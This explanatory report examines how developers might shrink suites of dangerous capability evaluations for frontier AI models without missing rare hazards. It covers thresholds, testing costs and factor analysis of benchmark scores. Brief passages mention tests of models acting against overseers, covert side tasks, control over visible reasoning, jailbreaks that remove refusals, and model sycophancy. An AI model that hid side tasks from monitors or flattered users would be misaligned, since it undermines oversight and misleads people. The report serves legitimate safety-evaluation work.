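# Choosing a small set of dangerous capability evaluations without missing rare hazards

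## Dangerous capability evaluations, the decisions they inform and their cost

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as developing software exploits or helping a novice make a pathogen. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. The results inform decisions about who gets access to a model and with what safeguards. A major model now goes through about twenty of these evaluations, a few of which take days or weeks. A handful might be enough, since models that score well on one evaluation tend to score well on the others. However, severe harm may come from an unusual ability that shows up in only one test, and a smaller set may leave that test out.

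Most dangerous capability evaluations fall in three domains. Biology and chemistry evaluations cover help with making or spreading a weapon. Cyber evaluations cover finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Autonomy and AI research evaluations cover models that could act against their overseers and models that could speed up AI development by taking over the work of AI researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 account of practice among the industry body's member developers, adds radiological and nuclear weapons.

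### Formats and terms

Question sets are the cheapest format. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Agentic tasks give the model tools, a computing environment and a budget, and let it work alone. Software or another model then grades the result. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they get. A human uplift trial compares two groups of people on the same task, one with access to the model and one with only ordinary online resources. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture of a model's abilities, while red-teaming and uplift studies take longer but provide more valid evidence of real-world risk.

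A few terms recur throughout. An item is one question or task. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule. A suite is the whole set of evaluations that a tester runs on a model. Results from several models form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark or item. Here is a made-up one, in percent:

| Model | Virology questions | Protocol troubleshooting | Sequence design | Exploit building | AI research tasks | Average |
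|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 70 | 35 | 65 | 65 |

Model D has the highest average and leads on four of the five tests. But if the developer decided beforehand that a score of 50 on exploit building calls for tighter access, only C reaches that threshold. The other four tests all rank the models in the same order, and anyone predicting C's exploit score from them would guess something between B's 20 and D's 35. If the developer drops the exploit test to save money, the ranking stays the same, but the table loses the only result that calls for tighter access.

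Every number in such a matrix depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to get a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model and its tests, gives several examples. Anthropic ran red-teaming and some of the biology tests largely on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, because refusals would have lowered the scores. It also ran every task in one cyber benchmark both with and without software that told the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early.

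Outside testers face the same choice of configuration. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with identical underlying weights, some with safeguards and one with none (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The variants differed sharply in how often they refused one of the tasks. A low score from a model that refuses is evidence about its safeguards but little evidence about its ability, so each row in a real score matrix has to represent a model in a particular configuration.

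### Thresholds

A capability threshold describes in advance an ability that a developer considers unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has two for biology and chemistry. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. For cyber, the dividing line is between meaningful assistance to human attackers and fully autonomous operations with new offensive techniques. For AI research, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons likely related to automation.

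Developers reach these verdicts separately for each model and domain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Astra and its sibling model Sol "Critical" in cyber and "High" in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached "High" in AI self-improvement. Developers do not average ratings across domains, so weak virology ability does not offset a "Critical" cyber rating.

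Within a domain, too, a threshold concerns the highest ability that a capable user could draw out. Three chemistry experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, which means it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it a 0. The mean is 2, which matches none of the ratings. The two high ratings matter most for a threshold decision because they suggest that some users can get specialist-level help, though the 0 suggests that not every user will.

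Testers use the same scores to show that a model has a dangerous capability, to rule one out, or to rank models, and each use requires different evidence. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a capability is present. Ruling one out is much harder, because a capable model may still fail due to clumsy prompting, a refusal, too few attempts or a badly chosen task. Ranking models only requires knowing which is more capable, not how close any of them is to causing harm.

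The Virology Capabilities Test is useless for ranking Claude Mythos 5 against Claude Opus 5, but it clearly shows that both beat the average human expert on its items. Anthropic recently updated its implementation of the test, and the order of the two models flipped. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59 in the old version, compared with 0.59 and 0.55 in the new one. Human experts average 0.221, far below both models in either version.

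There are two common arguments for ruling a capability out. The first is based on a bottleneck: if an attack requires every one of several steps, and the model cannot help with a step that the attackers cannot manage themselves, then the model does not make the attack possible. The weak point of this argument is the choice of step. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model that fails at thinking up new biological threats may still help in ways that nobody tested, and that an attacker might combine two models with complementary strengths. The second argument is that a new model is safe if it scores consistently below an older one that the developer already judged safe. This inference holds only if the tests would have detected any dangerous ability that the new model has and the old one lacks.

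Mythos 5.1 shows how the evidence combines. It passed most of the thresholds Anthropic had set for "notable capability" on its automated biology tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80, and beat the 75th percentile of human participants on an RNA design task. It did poorly on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged, with some uncertainty, that it does not reach CB-2. The reasons came mainly from people who had worked with the model, who found that it rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak plans until challenged, and sometimes misrepresented findings in the literature. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for this decision, so the CB-2 judgment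 depended on human assessment, the slowest part of the suite.

A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated (models already score near its maximum) and uses simulated people as targets.

### How large a suite is

The table lists nineteen evaluations from the Mythos 5.1 card that bear on dangerous capabilities. The card is more than 200 pages long, and most of it covers other topics.

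| Domain | Evaluation | What it involves | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Expert and non-expert red-teaming | People try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model | Panels of specialists, plus in-house science fellows |
| | Tabletop exercise | Teams plan a defence against an engineered crop pathogen | Five PhD biologists paired with language-model experts, 16 hours |
| | Long-form virology | Agentic design of pathogen acquisition | Two tasks |
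| | Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple-choice questions with images | Automated |
| | DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | Design of DNA fragments | Ten pathogens |
| | RNA sequence design | Agentic modelling and design | 8 attempts at 2 hours and 1 million tokens; 8 more at 24 hours and 2 million |
| | AAV capsid packaging | Agentic prediction of which virus shells assemble | 40 attempts at up to 24 hours and 2 million tokens |
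| Autonomy and AI research | CoBench | Diagnosis of past engineering faults at Anthropic | Automated |
| | Sunlight; Budget NanoGPT Speedrun; LMCA | Open-ended research, model training, conceptual argument | Run by the outside evaluator METR, 10 business days of access |
| | LinuxArena; SHADE-Arena; chain-of-thought controllability | Covert side tasks; control over visible reasoning | Automated |
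| Cyber | ExploitBench | Building exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 410 runs of up to 300 turns |
| | OSS-Fuzz; Firefox 147; ExploitGym | Work on software vulnerabilities | Automated |
| Manipulation | Influence campaign | Agentic campaign against simulated people | Automated |

OpenAI's suites are similar in size. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, lists eight evaluations in biology and chemistry alone. One is the same AAV task that Anthropic uses, and two have "troubleshooting" in their names. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its evaluations by the threshold they inform and lists the rest under "additional informational assessments". The suite keeps growing. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) points to three exploratory biology tests that he had not seen before. For one of them, OpenAI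 gathered 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics.

Developers repeat the exercise often. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 card on 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applied the same biology thresholds to a model that "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluation portfolio. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

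### What each format costs

Developers tend to state the effort behind these tests in tokens (word fragments), hours and people, so any dollar figure is a rough conversion. Question sets are very cheap to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. At those prices, the output for a thousand questions with 2,000-token answers would cost $80. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that an assessment made up mostly of automated benchmarks takes days.

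The cost of agentic tasks varies a lot. On the AAV task, the model makes eight attempts with each of five sets of resources. Each attempt may use up to 24 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, and two million tokens, so all forty could use 960 processor-hours and 80 million tokens. At the Mythos 5.2 prices, the tokens would cost between $640 and $3,200, depending on the mix of reading and writing, and the processor time would be extra. These totals are upper limits, since an attempt can stop early. The upper limit for ExploitBench is 123,000 turns of model interaction.

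Evaluations with human participants cost more than automated ones. Mythos 5.2's expert exercises had two scenarios with 16 participants each and a limit of 16 hours, according to figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If everyone used the full time, that is 512 hours of skilled work, or about $51,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. This is sixteen times the highest token bill for the AAV task, and it excludes the graders' pay. A controlled uplift trial also needs a second group who work without the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically to gauge the overall risk, instead of for each release. Anthropic says it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier.

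Some of the human work is needed only once. The RNA task compares models with 57 people who each had at most two to three hours, so the baseline took no more than 171 person-hours, and evaluators can reuse it for every later model. Dropping a test like this saves only the resources needed to run it again.

Calendar time may be the tightest limit, since an evaluator with only two or three weeks has to leave things out whatever its budget. The Frontier Model Forum allows from a few days to a couple of weeks for a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, got updated configurations on 6 November and filed its final report on 13 November, eighteen days after it first got access. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

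All of these figures describe real hazard tests on frontier models. Most of the expense lies in human studies and long agentic runs, but the statistical methods for shortening tests were developed on question sets, where there is the least to save.

### The selection problem

Suppose test $j$ costs $c_j$ and the tester can spend $B$. For a given model and threshold, the results of the full suite would support some verdict $d$. A smaller set of tests $S$ supports a verdict $d_S$, which may or may not be the same. The problem is to choose $S$ so that

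$$\Pr(d_S \neq d) \text{ is as small as possible, subject to } \sum_{j \in S} c_j \le B,$$

where the probability runs over the models that the tester expects to face. In practice a tester would penalise a missed hazard more heavily than a false alarm.

This goal differs from reproducing the full suite's scores on average or its ranking of models. In the made-up matrix, four of the five tests reproduce the ranking perfectly but get the verdict on model C wrong.

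The formula also assumes that $d$ is well defined, which it often isn't. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, and he asks what number would have triggered the next biology threshold. Without a stated rule for turning scores into a verdict, nobody can check whether a smaller suite would have led to the same verdict. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding what level of performance should cause concern is among the most challenging parts of the work. The full suite's verdict can also be wrong. If weak elicitation causes all nineteen evaluations to miss an ability, a subset that agrees with them perfectly will miss it too.

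Developers already trim their suites by judgement. Anthropic did not run its older automated AI-research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them. It plans to retire the DNA screening test because it no longer considers the results a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work biologically. METR started from Anthropic's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added only three tests. Mythos 5.1 performed impressively on the one with a clear numerical target and fell short of experts on the two that require the most judgement. METR drew on that contrast in concluding that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

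For quick comparisons between models, the Frontier Model Forum recommends tests that correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about dangerous domains without testing each one exhaustively. It also warns that two models may score similarly on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk. How much testing a developer can safely cut depends on how often that happens and whether the scores of past models show any sign of it.

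## When two evaluations measure the same thing

An evaluation is redundant, for a stated group of models, if the other evaluations already predict its result closely. To make this exact, a tester can predict each model's score $x_j$ on test $j$ from its scores on the other tests, call the prediction $\hat{x}_j$, and work out how much of the variation between models the prediction misses:

$$\text{unexplained share} = \frac{\text{mean of } (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2}{\text{variance of } x_j}$$

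The test is redundant if this unexplained share falls below a tolerance the tester sets in advance. In the made-up matrix of models A to D, the scores on virology, troubleshooting, sequence design and AI research differ only by a constant, so each predicts the others perfectly and the unexplained share is zero. The exploit scores have a correlation of only 0.47 with the rest, so a straight-line prediction leaves 78% unexplained (one minus the squared correlation).

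People also call two tests redundant when they cover the same content, or when dropping one would not change any decision. Tests often have one of these properties without the others. Anthropic's old and new implementations of the Virology Capabilities Test cover the same content but rank Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in opposite orders. Tests with little content in common can rank models almost identically. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly downloadable models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks are BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include evaluating logical formulas and spotting sarcasm, and MMLU-Pro, which covers fourteen academic subjects. The rank correlation between these two benchmarks was 0.96, and it was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups of models that Sha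 and Zhao checked.

Dropping MMLU-Pro barely changed the overall order of the models (Kendall's τ, which equals 1 for identical orders, was 0.946), but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Predicting one test from another with correlation $r$ leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations, which is 0.28 for $r = 0.96$ and 0.73 for $r = 0.68$. An error of 0.28 is harmless for a model far from a threshold, but it can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

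### The one-factor model

The simplest explanation for correlated scores is that every test draws on one underlying variable, the general factor. Let $z_{ij}$ be model $i$'s score on test $j$, rescaled so that each test has mean 0 and variance 1 across the models. Then

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's position on the general factor, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test is linked to the factor, and the remainder $u_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain. Under the factor model's assumptions, the remainders are uncorrelated with the general factor and with each other.

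The correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ is the average of $(\lambda_j g + u_j)(\lambda_k g + u_k)$. Multiplying out gives four terms, and the three that contain a remainder average to zero. Since $g^2$ averages 1, the correlation is $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

An analyst sees only the correlations and has to work backwards. With three tests this takes one line:

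$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

With more than three tests, different triples give slightly different estimates of the loadings. Analysts then often use maximum likelihood, choosing the loadings that make the observed correlations most probable. This also works for several factors, each with its own column of loadings.

A test's squared loading, $\lambda_j^2$, is the share of its variance explained by the general factor. The remainder, $1 - \lambda_j^2$, can be large even when the loading is high. At a loading of 0.9, it is 19% of the variance, so a model's score typically lies 0.44 standard deviations from what its general ability would predict. Correlations alone cannot show how much of that gap is due to chance and how much to a real ability that the other tests don't measure.

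### Counting the dimensions

Principal component analysis is another way to summarise a score matrix. Each component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The analyst chooses the first component's weights, whose squares must add up to 1, to make the sum vary as much as possible across models. The analyst then chooses each later component in the same way, but keeps it uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. With $p$ rescaled tests, the eigenvalues add up to $p$, so dividing an eigenvalue by $p$ gives that component's share of the total variance.

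Factor analysis separates what the tests share from each test's remainder, while principal component analysis mixes the two. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that using principal components amounts to setting every remainder to zero. If one benchmark has an odd answer format that causes certain models to make mistakes, a factor model can put the effect in that benchmark's remainder, whereas in a component analysis it distorts the estimates of ability.

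Some correlation arises by chance, so the first eigenvalue exceeds 1 even when the tests are unrelated. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates many random tables with the same numbers of rows and columns, finds their eigenvalues, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. The rule is demanding, since even a test unrelated to the other eleven would have an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and also fall below the threshold.

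The participation ratio gives a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no rule:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_k \ell_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \ell_k^2}$$

where $\ell_k$ are the eigenvalues. If one component holds all the variance, $d$ is 1. If $K$ components hold equal amounts and the others hold none, $d$ is $K$. Zhu's eigenvalues add up to 12, which leaves 2.47 for the eleven after the first. Supposing that these are equal, at about 0.22 each,

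$$d = \frac{12^2}{9.53^2 + 11 \times 0.2245^2} = \frac{144}{91.4} \approx 1.6$$

The supposition hardly matters, because the answer stays between 1.55 and 1.58 for any split compatible with a second eigenvalue of 0.91.

A ratio of 1.6 is consistent with a single ability, so it shouldn't be read as one ability and part of another. Twelve tests would have equal remaining eigenvalues if every pair had the same correlation, here 0.78, and a single factor can account for that pattern completely. The extra 0.6 comes from the variance in each test that the factor doesn't explain. Adding tests would barely raise the ratio. With a common correlation $r$, it is $p/(1+(p-1)r^2)$ for $p$ tests, which can never exceed $1/r^2$, or about 1.7. A hundred more tests could each measure a small ability of their own, and the ratio would hardly change. Sha and Zhao, who call the ratio "effective dimensionality",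 recommend it for screening a suite but warn against treating it as a literal count of abilities.

### What general benchmarks show

Evidence on general benchmarks, which test things like science knowledge, coding and office work, points to one dominant factor behind models' scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computed rank correlations for a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Sharing a category, such as coding, therefore raises the expected correlation between two benchmarks only a little.

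The finding is old for this field. Kearns recounts that Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from 29 models in 2023, and that a year later Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance among 591 models.

Zhu's study is more useful for choosing tests because Zhu also checked whether a single index is enough for prediction. The data are a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all the models itself with the same software. Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work: professional tasks, work in a computer terminal, banking workflows and customer-service tool use. Zhu tested whether these four measure something that the academic benchmarks don't, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

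The structural test showed no separate economic factor, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four benchmarks did group together, but the three factors were strongly correlated and Zhu treats the grouping as exploratory.

The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven, once using their average and once using three factor scores. The average left about 23% of the variance unexplained and the three factors left 19%. Using the factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, and the eight other benchmarks showed a similar gain on average. So the scores contained useful structure that a single index missed, though this structure was too weak for parallel analysis to retain.

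This result holds for linear prediction methods but reverses for tree-based ones, though those predicted worse overall. The predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three and a second version of the terminal benchmark, so some of the gain may come from having similar benchmarks in the suite. Zhu did not try withholding all four economic benchmarks together, which would be closer to what happens when a developer drops a whole domain. Even with eleven other benchmarks as predictors, the better method had a typical error of 0.43 standard deviations.

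A second dimension also appears in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first principal component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was borderline under parallel analysis, with positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding, visual reasoning and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch filled in many missing scores using the most similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform than they are.

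Later data suggest that the second component reflects something real. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models in most generations have scored above their general level on software engineering. Their shortfall in maths may be shrinking, since the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

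The number of factors an analyst reports depends heavily on the data and on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor across ten benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. They used the same leaderboard as Zhu, so the two results are not independent. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three passed parallel analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors, which Zhu attributes partly to a looser rule that keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

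| Source | Data | Share of total variance in the first dimension | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 kept |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 kept |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 models, 6 benchmarks | 76% | Participation ratio 1.7 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Response matrix across benchmarks | Almost 70% | Up to 3 kept |
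| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half | 1 clear, 1 borderline |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Not given | 8 kept |

### The effect of which models are compared

The correlation between two tests depends on which models are included. Suppose that scores on both tests rise over the years, that release date accounts for 60% of the variance on each, and that the remaining variation on one test is unrelated to that on the other. The correlation is then 0.6 across all the models but zero among models released in the same month.

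Real leaderboards have this problem to varying degrees. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. The long-fiction benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could differ more from those of other tests.

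Zhu removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing what was left. For example, if two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.78 and release date accounts for half the variance in each, the adjusted correlation is $(0.78 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.56$. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variance in the dominant factor. Removing the trend cut that factor's share of the variance explained by the three extracted factors together from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point increase to a 33-point fall, and the fall grows from 15 to 24 points when Zhu keeps only one configuration of each model.

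Model size can have the same effect. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on nineteen BIG-Bench Hard tasks and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for parameter count. According to Zhu's summary of the thesis, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of it. Kearns also built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, plus error, produce the scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and its ability estimates predicted unseen tasks better than those based on principal components.

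The selection of models can even change a correlation's sign. Sha and Zhao compared scores on MATH, a set of maths problems, with scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 that over-represents well-known ones. Adjusting for model size within the subset hardly changed the negative correlation, so differences in training may be part of the cause. A developer who had only those 188 models would conclude that improving a model on one benchmark makes it worse on the other.

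Scores on different benchmarks may be less alike among frontier models, which matter most for dangerous capability evaluations. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall performance and computed the participation ratio for 500 models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. These are open models from before March 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about today's frontier. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a similar pattern over time in a set of models that includes those of the leading companies. The first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, after reasoning models arrived. However, the groups contain only eight and four models, and Krakauer says the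 later split cannot be confirmed statistically.

Removing the date trend is not always right, because the trend includes real progress. If a new model is much better than its predecessors in general, it is reasonable to expect that it is also better at building exploits. But a developer cannot use a date-driven correlation to judge whether the model is unusually good at exploits compared with others released around the same time. That requires the correlation among those contemporaries, which tends to be lower and is estimated from fewer models.

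### Whole-benchmark scores and single items

Most of these analyses reduce each benchmark to its average score. Averaging over hundreds of items cancels much of the luck in individual answers, but it also hides any differences between the items, so analyzing item-level data can give a different number of dimensions than analyzing the averages.

Analyzing individual questions instead of category scores can make a benchmark appear to measure more distinct things or fewer. Sha and Zhao obtained a participation ratio of 1.1 from MMLU-Pro's fourteen subject scores but 6.8 from its individual questions. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of using software tools, the second component explained 26% of the variance in category scores but only 5% in single items. Pass/fail data also inflate item-level ratios, roughly doubling them by Sha and Zhao's estimate. The coding benchmark BigCodeBench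 has a ratio of 29, but only eight of its components explained more variance than those from randomly shuffled data, and only the first two recurred with any consistency when they split the models into halves.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of structure at the item level. It uses confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst first specifies which items belong to which factor, then checks how well that arrangement fits. Using data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the study compared six arrangements by how well each told right answers from wrong ones in held-out data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A general factor alone scored 0.90. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Six unrelated benchmark factors without a general one also scored 0.95, but they fitted the correlations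 between items less well. Keeping the general factor and letting the benchmark factors correlate with each other gave the closest fit but scored only 0.77, a sign of overfitting.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which analyzes 5,055 models and 858 items, also reports factors that largely follow the benchmarks the items came from. One is dominated by TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Items in a benchmark could share both a real ability and a question format, and the factor analysis cannot separate the two. Either way, a general factor misses something specific to the benchmark, which is hard to see from averages alone.

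The way a suite divides its items into tests also affects its general factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index builds its general score from benchmark averages because item-level results are often unavailable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, points out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would in effect double its weight. By the same logic, the general factor of a suite with eight biology tests and one cyber test would be weighted towards biology. The cyber test could then look like an outlier simply because the suite has no other cyber tests.

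### Why the scores move together

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor, which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

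Psychologists have argued over the same question for a century. Krakauer explains that the general factor in human test scores is a statistical regularity, which does not have to come from a single mental capacity. Tests can also correlate because each draws on an overlapping mix of many processes. AI models' scores correlate for further reasons, including overlapping training data and developers optimising for known benchmarks.

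If the deep explanation is right, a developer could drop a test that has been redundant for past models and expect it to stay redundant. If the contingent explanation is right, the test will stay redundant only while developers keep improving the abilities together. A company that invested heavily in finding software flaws could produce a model that is far better at building exploits than one would predict from its other scores, and no one could have foreseen this from the old score matrix.

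Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's concentration on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Sha and Zhao's BigCodeBench results also fit this view, since the second component there separates code-specialised models from general-purpose ones. Epoch thinks heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could still generalise widely. Early language models are some evidence for the deep view, because training on broad web text let them beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

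Epoch suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, to see whether its scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. A developer knows this at least in outline, and could check whether a test still correlates with the rest of the suite after the developer changes its training priorities.

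## Whether tests of hazards share one underlying ability

Tests of hazards may not share a general factor, even if tests of science, coding and office work share a strong one. Most published evidence on hazards comes from question sets and refusal tests, many of which measure whether a model is willing to help rather than whether it can.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do when it tries, such as writing a working exploit. A disposition is something it tends to do, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user. People call tests of both "safety benchmarks", but a dangerous capability evaluation measures only capability.

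Many scores combine a model's willingness to answer dangerous requests with its ability to answer them correctly. Suppose a model complies with a share $c$ of dangerous requests and answers a share $k$ of those correctly. A single request then gets dangerous help with probability $c \times k$. This is 9% both for a capable model that usually refuses ($c = 0.1$, $k = 0.9$) and for a weak model that usually complies ($c = 0.9$, $k = 0.1$). An attacker may be able to remove the refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat them), further training or stolen weights. Then $c$ rises to 1, and the probability of dangerous help rises to 90% for the capable model and 10% for the weak one.

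Tests of disposition, which measure what a model tends to do, are still useful for judging safeguards, and they often cover the same domains as capability tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, covers cyber, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). A disposition test could replace a capability test only if the two were reliably related. That is doubtful, because a company can change a model's refusal rate by adding a filter, without changing the model's capabilities.

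### Which safety benchmarks follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. The researchers worried that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks. The first component explained 71% of the variance, so they used each model's score on it as a measure of general ability. They then computed the rank correlation between this measure and scores on each safety benchmark.

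| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | More hazardous knowledge | 0.88 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | More hazardous knowledge | 0.86 |
| WMDP, chemical security | More hazardous knowledge | 0.81 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | More resistance to attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
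| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's opinion | −0.67 |

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help an attacker. Ren and colleagues reverse its scores so that more knowledge counts as less safe, but the table shows the scores in their original direction. Every knowledge test has a correlation above 0.8. The disposition tests have negative correlations, which means the more capable models of 2024 tended to be more sycophantic and somewhat easier to jailbreak.

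WMDP therefore behaved much like another general benchmark. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, which implies a typical loading of $\sqrt{0.675}$, or 0.82, under a one-factor model. The three WMDP figures are similar. If the biology and cyber questions had only general ability in common, their scores would correlate at roughly $0.88 \times 0.86$, or 0.75.

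These figures probably overstate how redundant the tests are for today's frontier models, because the 26 models varied so widely. They ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and training compute had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the biosecurity score. Even with a correlation of 0.88, a straight-line prediction would leave about 23% of the variance unexplained.

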